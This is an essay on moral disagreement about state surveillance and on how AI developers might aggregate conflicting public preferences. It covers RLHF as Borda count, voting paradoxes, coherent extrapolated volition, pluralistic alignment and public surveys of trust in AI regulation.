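Some realists predict that people would agree under good conditions. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that real disagreements make this doubtful. One of their examples resembles the case of the monitored country. Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right.

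The two groups also answered factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would have caused suffering, and their answers did not differ significantly. Doris and Plakias concluded that the disagreement wasn't about the facts. They also concluded that it wasn't due to partiality, since nobody had a stake in an invented town.

This is suggestive, but the data were unpublished and others interpret them differently. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which Fitzpatrick takes as a sign that they too cared about his liberty. On that reading, both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony but weighed them differently. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that answers to this case do reveal partiality and other defects that ideal judges would not have.

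Doris and Plakias also used Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on honour in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. Critics objected that this may show only a difference in how strongly people disapprove of violence, not a disagreement about whether it is wrong. The same objection applies to surveys of surveillance in which two publics differ mainly in whether they answer "definitely" or "probably".

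The critics preferred an example from the Mexican state of Chiapas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, rural Maya people there did not judge a harmful action to be worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm, whereas urban Maya people nearby did. Doris and his co-authors accept this as a compelling case of systematic moral difference. They call their conclusions tentative and add that some versions of moral realism don't require people to agree, even in ideal conditions.

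Fitzpatrick's main objection matters most for polling. Most moral judgments seem to be quick and automatic, and people absorb the norms behind them from those around them. Two groups with different first reactions might still agree after adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until these fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Someone who taps "somewhat accept" on a phone hasn't done this, so the poll of the monitored country measures a disagreement between first reactions. Pollsters could ask both publics what they think the cameras achieve, then compare people with the same factual beliefs. This would show whether the publics disagree about more than the facts, but not which side is right.

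### Whether informed people would still approve

The American philosopher Richard Brandt had made a similar attempt decades earlier. His 1954 study of the Hopi people found that they differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes, and that differences in factual beliefs did not seem to explain this. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that a person's desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to sound logic.

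Peter Railton developed a related idea in the 1980s. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his condition would want the actual Lonnie to choose clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Railton asks what the informed person would want for the uninformed one because their situations differ; the informed Lonnie does not have to guess which drink would help.

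On this view, the approval of the two-thirds counts only if they would still approve after learning how often the software flags innocent people, who can search the records, and what has happened to the government's opponents. The same test applies to the dissenters, some of whom may not know that robberies have fallen. Railton also separated what is good for a person from what is morally right. What is right depends, for him, on what a fully informed person would approve of if they counted everyone's interests equally. A fully informed majority could therefore still be wrong if the cameras helped each of them a little and harmed the other third a great deal.

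It is hard to find out what informed people would say. In experiments, telling people about possible misuse has lowered their approval of government systems, but learning one fact does not make them fully informed. Suppose that approval in the monitored country falls from 67% to 50% when residents read a true story about a journalist whom the police tracked, and rises to 75% when they read an equally true story about a kidnapped child whom the cameras helped to find. If people read both, the result may depend on which story came last or had the better photograph. Brandt wanted the facts to be vivid, but vividness can change a desire without giving anyone a reason to change it. For example, a diner who vividly pictures digestion may lose their appetite without learning anything bad about the food.

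People can learn some of the relevant facts only through experience. Those who have always been watched and critics who grew up unwatched each lack the other's experience. Philosophers including David Sobel and Connie Rosati have doubted that anyone could know what all the lives open to them would be like and still compare them from a single point of view. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to align AI with what people would want if they knew more, faces the same difficulty.

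Researchers can partly determine what residents would want on reflection. They could bring a random sample of residents together for several days with advocates of both sides, and poll them before and after. They could also interview people who have lived for years both in the monitored country and outside it, though people who emigrate tend to differ from those who stay. If approval held up in both groups, it would be much better evidence of residents' considered views than the original poll. The two-thirds approval in that poll would show little about those views if approval collapsed in both groups.

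### Preferences that adapt to what is available

People can have all the facts and still want too little, because they may stop wanting what they can't have. *Sour grapes*, a 1982 essay by the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, begins from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't want the grapes because he can't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him, even though doing so would be harmless if all that mattered were satisfying wants. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. Residents who can't remove the cameras may likewise stop caring about privacy, and the government can't then use their indifference to justify the cameras.

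People who adapt their preferences to what they can have are only sometimes making a mistake. A fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour believes something false, but a fox who loses interest in grapes does not. A survey can detect false beliefs by checking whether residents overestimate how much crime surveillance cameras prevent, but it can't easily detect a loss of interest. People can also adapt on purpose, as a Stoic does when he trains himself to want only what he can have, and he has arguably chosen his own character. Some philosophers therefore think adaptation is troubling when people don't know what caused it. For them, it would matter whether residents still approved after learning why they approve.

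The economist Amartya Sen noticed the problem in a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. The widows were probably in worse condition but had learned to expect less. Sen concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, not only how satisfied they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this into a list of central capabilities, which includes taking part in politics, speaking and associating freely, and being free from unwarranted searches. If the cameras keep people away from protests, the monitored country falls short on this list even if its residents are content.

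Outsiders can abuse this argument by calling any choice they dislike adaptive and ignoring it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Serene Khader's book of that name, sets out Khader's narrower definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and if we believe they might change it after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. It need not be irrational or unconscious. On this definition, a critic can't infer from the residents' approval that something has gone wrong with them. The critic first has to show that people can't flourish under the cameras, which is the point in dispute.

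Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and critics of the monitored country could make all of them. They could take approval for a deep preference when people only chose the best option on offer, perhaps cameras over a violent police force. They could overlook a trade-off, as when someone accepts tracking because they need the train to get to work. Or they could mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader's remedy is to start with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. The reviewer thinks Khader is too sensitive about criticising cultures, and objects that people's preferences may be non-autonomous even if saying so has unwelcome consequences. Khader's method also assumes that people can speak freely with the outsider, and residents of the monitored country may not be able to if the government can see who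 visits whom.

### Why critics' views deserve the same suspicion

The critics' opinions have causes too. A German may dislike cameras because of lessons about the secret police, and an American because of films in which surveillance is always sinister. People in safe, rich countries have also adapted to their circumstances, and may value privacy highly because they have rarely had to fear walking home.

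Philosophers call a belief "safe" if the person could not easily have been mistaken using the same method. A critic who trusted their teachers and newspapers would probably have reached the opposite conclusion, and approved of the cameras, if they had grown up in the monitored country and trusted the ones there. If that makes the residents' approval unreliable, it makes the critic's rejection unreliable too. But the argument depends on what counts as the same method. Trusting newspapers that compete with one another and can criticise the government is arguably a better method than trusting a single state broadcaster.

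How people came to hold a belief can also be a reason to trust it. People who read their own secret police files learned what informers do and how officials use the information they collect. This is better evidence about surveillance than a film, which mostly shows what its screenwriters imagined. Residents who have lived with cameras for ten years without seeing any abuse also have evidence, though it is weaker if the government hides abuses or if the abuses mainly affect other people.

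Both publics should therefore face the same tests. Researchers could tell the critics about crimes the cameras solved, and the residents about people the police wrongly tracked. If only one public changed its mind, that would be a reason to give its opinion more weight, because its members would at least be responding to evidence.

### The dissenting third

To people who think individuals have rights against the majority, the views of the two-thirds are largely irrelevant. A right to move about untracked would protect very little if a majority could vote it away. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason to discount some of the majority's wishes. He distinguished people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about how others should live, and thought that counting the second kind undermines equal concern for everyone. A resident who wants cameras on their own street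 to feel safe has the first kind of preference, while one who wants the state to monitor foreigners has the second. A poll that measures only whether people accept the system counts both kinds together.

It matters a great deal who the dissenters are. If a tenth of the population belongs to a minority that rejects the cameras by nine to one, and 73% of everyone else approves, national approval is 67%. Approval could be the same in a country whose dissenters are scattered at random. The cameras may do much more harm in the first country, because the police can concentrate on one group, most of whose members already object and who will never outvote the rest.

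No government could get everyone's actual consent. Some people reject taxes, and if a third of residents could veto policing, they would be deciding for the other two-thirds. Political philosophers have proposed a less demanding standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* calls "public reason". Under this standard, a government may use force only if it can justify doing so by principles that all citizens could reasonably accept. Simply hating the police would not be grounds for blocking the cameras, but the government must answer an objector who fears that officials will use the records against a lawful religion, even if only 2% of citizens share that concern. It might do so by requiring a judge's permission for each search, deleting records after a week or keeping cameras away from places of worship. However, people also disagree about what is reasonable,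 and a majority may be inclined to call its opponents unreasonable.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume rejected the argument that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He wrote that a poor man who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule just because he could jump into the sea. The dissenters in the monitored country likewise need money, a passport and somewhere that will admit them. Those whom the police watch most closely may find it hardest to leave, and even if they could, they would lose their homes and families.

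Being able to reverse the arrangement is probably more important, because it protects people who want to stay, and it protects everyone if the two-thirds are mistaken or change their minds. But surveillance can make the arrangement harder to reverse. Opponents have to meet, recruit and march, and a government with five years of records of everyone's movements can find out who did. A country could therefore hold free elections and still make it dangerous to campaign against the cameras. The same 67% would be a much better argument for keeping the system if it expired every few years unless parliament renewed it, and if an independent court controlled access to the records.

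### What each position needs from a survey

The poll question was whether people accept the system. That is close to the right question only for someone who wants to know how many people's wishes the system satisfies, and that person would also want to know how strongly people feel.

| Position | What the 67% is evidence of | What else to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare is the satisfaction of people's wants | Welfare, but only roughly | How much would you give up to keep or remove the cameras? |
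| Relativism | The society's standards | Would you accept the same tracking by a neighbour or an employer? |
| Realism | What is right, but weakly | What do you think the cameras achieve, and how did you learn that? |
| Informed preference | Very little, until people know more | Do you still approve after several days of hearing both sides? |
| Capabilities (Sen and Nussbaum) | Contentment, which may be adaptive | Have you avoided a protest, a clinic or a friend because of the cameras? |
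| Rights and public reason | Popular support, which doesn't justify violating rights | What do you object to, and could you safely campaign against it? |

If approval rose from 67% to 95%, people who hold these positions would react differently. Someone who judges a society by how many wants it satisfies would probably consider the question nearly settled, and a relativist would be more confident about what the society's standards are. Defenders of rights would want to know who the remaining 5% were, and whether the other dissenters had changed their minds, left the country or stopped answering honestly.

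## Building divergent judgments into an alignment target

An AI developer has to decide how its system should act when publics disagree, even if no survey or philosophical argument has settled who is right. For example, one public may think a city whose cameras identify everyone would be safe, while another thinks it would be dystopian. The developer could train the system to follow the average of people's current preferences, or what people would want if they knew more. It could also hold the system to principles both publics endorse, or have it represent the disagreement without resolving it.

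### Averaging current preferences

Many chatbots already learn something close to an average. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

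After that, the developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this treats differences between people as noise. The method combines people's views into one score even when they really disagree, and the developer may never have thought about how to combine them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that rates each answer by the average chance that a person prefers it to one of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real systems follow the rule only roughly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds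 acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

Borda count ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Few of them want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 point to each of the 80% who are well off, and including it is worth 10 points to each of the other 20%. Including it would do more good (an average of 2 points per person against 0.8), but it loses the comparison 80 to 20. A chatbot trained on feedback from people whom the police rarely stop could likewise learn to omit advice on contesting a false facial-recognition match.

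Training can also turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. If 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A scores about 0.2 higher than B. A setting called β controls how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, the odds of it giving A become e^(0.2β) to 1. The chatbot then gives A 55% of the time if β is 1 and 98% if β is 20.

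Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises the more basic objection that current preferences are a poor guide to what AI should do. People want things that harm them, want to restrict how others live, or have learned to want little. One reply is that developers can at least combine preferences more carefully. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for using voting theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one, which can reveal where people are split, though the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

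### Three publics and three futures

The choice of future can depend heavily on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's rankings or ratings into one choice. In an invented example, three publics must choose among pervasive monitoring (S), monitoring only by warrant (M) and little monitoring (F). For simplicity, everyone in a public ranks the three the same way, although members differ over which futures they would call intolerable.

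| Public | Share of population | Ranking | Call S intolerable | Call M intolerable | Call F intolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | S, M, F | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 35% | F, M, S | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| C | 25% | M, F, S | 30% | 10% | 15% |

If the developer counts only first choices, S wins with 40%, against 35% for F and 25% for M, even though 60% of people rank S last.

Borda count can also use points, with each percent of the population giving two to its favourite future and one to its second choice. M then gets 40 + 35 + 50 = 125 points, F gets 70 + 25 = 95, and S gets 80. M also beats S by 60 to 40 and F by 65 to 35 in pairwise votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they train the reward model. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win and would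 also choose M.

The rules agree on M partly by luck. Suppose that public B distrusts judges and would rather have the state watch everyone than only the people a judge picks out, and so ranks the futures F, S, M. Then 75% prefer S to M, 65% prefer M to F, and 60% prefer F to S. Whichever future the developer picks, a majority would prefer another. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every such difficulty while meeting a few mild conditions.

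In that case S would win on Borda points, with 115 to 95 for F and 90 for M. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to a reward model, but misreporting can backfire. If B really preferred M to S and put M last only to help F, it would get S, the future it likes least.

Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose two slightly worse versions of S join the original list, and everyone ranks them just below S. If first place earns four points and fifth earns none, S now wins with 280 points to 245 for M and 215 for F, although 60% of people still prefer M. Language models can easily cause this problem because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

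None of these rules uses the last three columns of the table, which come closest to showing which futures people consider dystopian. A developer could first exclude any future that more than a third of any public calls intolerable. This would rule out S, because 60% of B call it intolerable, and F, because 50% of A do, leaving only M.

Applying the rule to each public separately changes the result. Across the whole population, 32.5% call S intolerable, so S would pass if the developer applied the same limit to everyone together. The rule protects only the groups the developer counts as publics, so a persecuted minority that makes up 2% of A could reject S unanimously without affecting the result.

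The rule can also exclude all three futures. This would happen if 40% of A called M intolerable too, even though only about 24% of the whole population would be rejecting M. The developer could then choose the future whose highest rejection rate in any one public is lowest, which is still M (40%, against 50% for F and 60% for S). The developer could instead leave things as they are, but that favours whichever public already has what it wants. If the city already has pervasive monitoring, people in A who merely dislike M have a reason to call it intolerable, because excluding all three futures would keep the monitoring in place.

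### Weighting people or countries

If the three publics are countries with one vote each, S loses its lead on first choices, and M still wins both pairwise votes. But suppose that A has 60% of the population and the other two have 20% each. S then beats M by 60 to 40 if the developer counts people, but loses to M by two to one if the developer counts countries.

Counting people treats everyone equally but lets a few populous countries decide for the rest. Counting each country equally protects small countries, but it gives one Icelander as much weight as several thousand Indians and ignores people who disagree with their national majority. A developer could require a majority of both people and countries, but then neither S nor M would pass in the example with a 60% public.

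The data that developers use rarely fit either principle. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's collective alignment project lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. For a question about cameras in one city, the people the cameras would record arguably have the strongest claim to a say.

### Extrapolating what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Similarly, if someone accepts cameras only because they believe cameras prevent most murders, the system would work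 out what they would want if they knew how many murders cameras prevent.

The system would also estimate how reliable each extrapolation was. A wish has "spread" if the system can't predict it. It has "muddle" if it contradicts itself, as when a resident would complain about the cameras if the city installed them and about crime if it didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

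The system would weigh how strong and clear people's verdicts on surveillance were rather than take a majority vote, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one of 60%. Preventing an outcome would also require less agreement than bringing one about, so B's objections could stop the system from imposing S more easily than A's support could make it do so. Where people's extrapolated wishes did not converge, the system would leave the choice open. In the same document, however, Yudkowsky revised part of this. He removed these rules about agreement from the fixed starting procedure, which should mainly find out what procedure humanity would want, and made them features of a world that people might choose to live in.

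The main moral objection is that an informed majority can still be cruel. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80% of people would vote to strip the other 20% of their say, and accepts that the procedure does not rule this out. He replies that programmers who wrote in a list of rights would impose their own morality on everyone and probably get some of the rights wrong. They could instead refuse to run the system, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and say only yes or no.

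This reply limits the programmers' power but doesn't remove it, because the Last Judge would also apply somebody's morality. Still, a single veto gives much less power than writing the rules, and it fits the principle that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

It is also unclear whether extrapolated wishes would agree on much. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. If learning changes people's wants that much, an extrapolated resident might reject or welcome cameras for reasons no actual resident would recognise. Yudkowsky would give such distant wishes little power to bring about outcomes but more power to prevent them. Nobody can extrapolate wishes this way today, and Yudkowsky conceded that the remaining problems might be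 "impossible or ill-defined". Developers can approximate a small part of the process by informing people before asking for their views.

### Principles that people endorse for different reasons

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks the task is to find fair principles for AI rather than discover the true morality and program it in. People who reason well will go on disagreeing about how to live. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that they can still reach an "overlapping consensus", in which they accept the same principles for a particular purpose but have different reasons. A Muslim, a socialist and a libertarian could all endorse a rule that AI must not track people based on how they worship. The Muslim might appeal to duty to God, the socialist to equality, and the libertarian to people's ownership of themselves.

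Gabriel sees three problems with having an AI system follow the principles of whatever society it operates in. Oppressive practices can be popular. Decent societies with different principles still come into conflict. And advanced AI may be hard to divide along national borders, much as the internet kept many of its original design principles despite governments' efforts to localise it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles with worldwide support, and considers human rights the best-known candidate because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them.

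Publics can agree that surveillance should respect privacy but mean different things by the word. Public A might think S respects privacy as long as only the police see the recordings, while B thinks identifying passers-by already violates it. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including privacy, but the documents disagreed about what the principles mean and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many choices open, and rights to receive goods and services have less. Gabriel concedes that it may be premature to speak of a consensus.

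One reply is that a thin agreement can still rule out the worst uses. Another is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a police officer, a robbery victim or a member of a watched minority could well insist on warrants. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control and no large gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. These are guesses about an imaginary choice, and a supporter of S could argue that people behind the veil would fear crime most.

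Researchers have begun to test principles as well as the models trained on them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates lists of principles for AI on fairness and consensus, two criteria it bases on Rawls's idea of public reason. That standard is stricter than the exclusion rule in the example. The rule keeps M because few people call it intolerable, but an overlapping consensus on M would require all three publics to endorse it and to keep endorsing it after living with it.

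### Three ways to represent disagreement

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect or accommodate a range of values instead of a single set. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms, one of which is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

| Form | What the model does | How it would answer whether a city should identify everyone on camera | Main difficulty |
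|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | It would set out the cases for S, M and F | Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Adopts a requested perspective faithfully | It would answer as a privacy campaigner or a police chief might | Somebody must decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may stereotype them |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | For the three publics together, it would favour S 40% of the time, F 35% and M 25% | Somebody must choose the population, and harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them |

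An Overton answer would probably help a council that is still making up its mind, although it could present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one if the range of acceptable views is badly chosen. Distributional pluralism is better suited to predicting how a public would answer a survey than to giving advice, because a user who asked for advice would in effect get a view picked at random from those the public holds.

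A distributional model has to match the full spread of a population's answers. On the World Values Survey question about video surveillance, a model that always said "probably" would give the most common American answer but leave out the 56% of Americans who answered differently. Sorensen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole distributions instead of averages. They also report evidence that standard alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic, as one would expect if training exaggerates narrow majorities.

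Newer work suggests that Overton pluralism may not need several models. An earlier method used several models to represent different communities and another to summarise their answers, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. Faithful steering is harder to verify. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models followed an organisation's way of making decisions, and found that in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed it. A model steered towards German views on privacy could likewise give the expected answers about cameras for the wrong reasons, and then fail to reflect those views on an unfamiliar question.

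Critics can object that representing a disagreement doesn't resolve it, since a city either installs the cameras or doesn't. Defenders can reply that the council should decide, not an assistant, but this reply works only while the council still makes the decision.

### Attempts with real data

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

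These results are a poor guide for programming cars because the visitors were volunteers and the site made them choose who should die. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that when people could also choose to have the car treat everyone equally, most preferred that to favouring people by age, sex or status. A poll that offered only S and F would also leave out an option that most people prefer to the winner. F would win by 60 to 40, and the poll wouldn't show that 65% of people prefer M to F. Gabriel cites the Moral Machine while arguing that data about human judgments can't settle what AI should value, because the people who supply the data may be wrong.

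GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2023, compares a language model's answers with those of people in different countries. Its questions come from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists GlobalOpinionQA among the widely used tests of distributional alignment. The model Durmus and colleagues tested answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's opinions but sometimes produced stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably make it answer like speakers of the language.

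That model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The test also can't correct for errors in the surveys it relies on. If Chinese respondents overstate their approval of surveillance because they are afraid, a model that matches their answers perfectly will reproduce the overstatement.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project made an early attempt to train a model on public input. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting principles. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to those it used to train Claude 3.

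Anthropic's newest project, the Public Record, measures public opinion without training a model on it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. With trust this low, asking the public for input may not satisfy people as long as the companies choose the questions and the aggregation rule.

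OpenAI's collective alignment project led to changes in its Model Spec. Participants disagreed with the Spec mainly about political and sexual content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared, and was less likely to change more fundamental rules. It set some proposals aside, partly because people who judge single answers may not consider risks such as mass political persuasion. It did not check the final proposals with participants. Public input therefore had the most influence where people agreed and the rules were least fundamental, and the project left conflicts between cultures for later work.

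*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset released by OpenAI researchers in January 2026, contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. Some of these criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. The full version keeps such conflicts. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

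In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare existing models and did not train a new one.

The Collective Intelligence Project also turns public input into tests. In 2025, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias. Agreement across the political groups on what counts as bias exceeded 70%. The organisation reports that its evaluations influenced how developers tuned their models, but it does not say which models changed or how. It is also using its Global Dialogues, which Agnew calls "ground truth", to test whether models can predict the answers of particular groups. But the dialogues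 have too few participants per country to show whether a model represents any one country well.

### Assistants and systems that shape a society

An assistant that adapts to local views mainly affects the person using it. It can explain the case for warrants to someone in Berlin and the case for public order to someone in Beijing, and either of them can disagree, ask for the other side or use a different assistant. If the developer has misjudged what Germans think, the damage is usually limited. Adapting to a country carries a risk where dissent is dangerous, because the assistant may repeat the official view to people who doubt it. Adapting to the user's own request instead, and defaulting to an Overton answer (one that presents the range of reasonable views) on contested questions, would reduce that risk.

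A system that runs a country's cameras, directs its police and decides who may travel affects people who never chose to use it. It can't give A pervasive monitoring and B almost none if they live on the same streets. Distributional pluralism makes no sense here either, since choosing between S, M and F by lottery each day would give nobody a society they asked for. The developer or the government has to choose one arrangement, and any mistake in weighting or aggregation then affects everyone at once.

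Such a system could also change the preferences it is supposed to follow. If it controlled what people read and punished objectors, approval of monitoring might rise from, say, 40% to 90%, and a system that aimed to satisfy current preferences would count that as success. Extrapolating what people would want if they knew more is meant to guard against this, but an operator who controlled the extrapolation could claim that the objectors would come to agree.

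Gabriel warns that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology could lead to domination, and suggests that different kinds of AI call for different principles. Yudkowsky worries that if programmers fix the rules for combining people's wishes, their mistakes could last forever, so his procedure starts with humanity as a whole. A collective process could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but a process that began by granting each individual's wish could not rewrite the rules between individuals.

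The more power a system has, the more weight its developer should give to intense objections and to whether people can reverse the choice. In the example, this strengthens the case for M, because monitoring as pervasive as that in S can make it dangerous to campaign for change. If 40% of A also found M intolerable, an assistant could still explain all three futures to all three publics, but a developer would have no good basis for giving one system control of monitoring in all three publics.

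## Deciding which AI rules should be global and which local

Countries can keep different rules on AI as long as each country's choice mainly affects people who live there and can change it. Otherwise there is a case for a common rule, but someone has to write and enforce it. People surveyed widely support regulating AI but agree much less about who should be in charge.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

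Across 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55% of people trust their own country to regulate AI, 53% trust the EU, 37% trust the US and 27% trust China. These levels of trust vary widely between countries, as a selection of eight shows.

| Country surveyed | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
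| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

More than half of adults trusted their own country in 16 of the 25 countries, the EU in 13, the US in seven and China in four. A global regulator that answered to the EU would therefore begin without majority trust in 12 of these countries, and one that answered to China would begin without it in 21.

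National regulators are not every public's first choice either. Nigerians, Kenyans and Greeks trusted all three foreign powers to regulate AI more than they trusted their own country. They may not want Washington or Beijing to write their laws, though, since a Nigerian could have been thinking of how well the American government controls American companies.

Trust in a regulator also depends heavily on politics. In the US, 54% of Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the US, compared with 15% of those on the left. Among Germans who like the right-wing populist AfD, 43% trusted the EU, compared with 78% of other Germans. In most countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party trusted national regulation more than other people did. An election could therefore change who trusts a regulator even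 if its rules stayed the same.

Pew did not survey China. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, used parallel surveys in China and the US and found that each public trusted its own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. People who supported international cooperation trusted all of these bodies more, including the rival government, but they may be more trusting in general.

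People may more readily accept a body that belongs to no single power. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv showed pairs of proposals for an international AI agreement to 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US. The proposals varied at random in how many countries took part, who wrote them (the UN, the EU, the US, China, or India and Brazil together), how they would be enforced and what they covered. Across the six countries, people preferred UN-led proposals, broad membership and at least some enforcement.

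### What rules people want

Publics that differ widely in their trust in AI support more regulation at similar rates. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) report in *Click, Trust, Rule* that 82% of 13,515 internet users in 16 countries agreed that their government needed to do more to regulate AI. Ipsos conducted the survey in February and March 2025 for Carleton University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada. In the two African countries surveyed, Kenya and South Africa, 76% of respondents trusted AI and 86% wanted their governments to do more to regulate it. In North America, 31% trusted AI, but 80% still wanted their governments to do more.

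*Ipsos Global Survey* (2025), an article by the same researchers on the results, suggests that people embrace new technology because they believe good governance will make it accountable. This is plausible, but wanting a government to do "more" doesn't mean supporting any particular rule. A German and an Indonesian could both want more, even if their countries' existing laws are very different.

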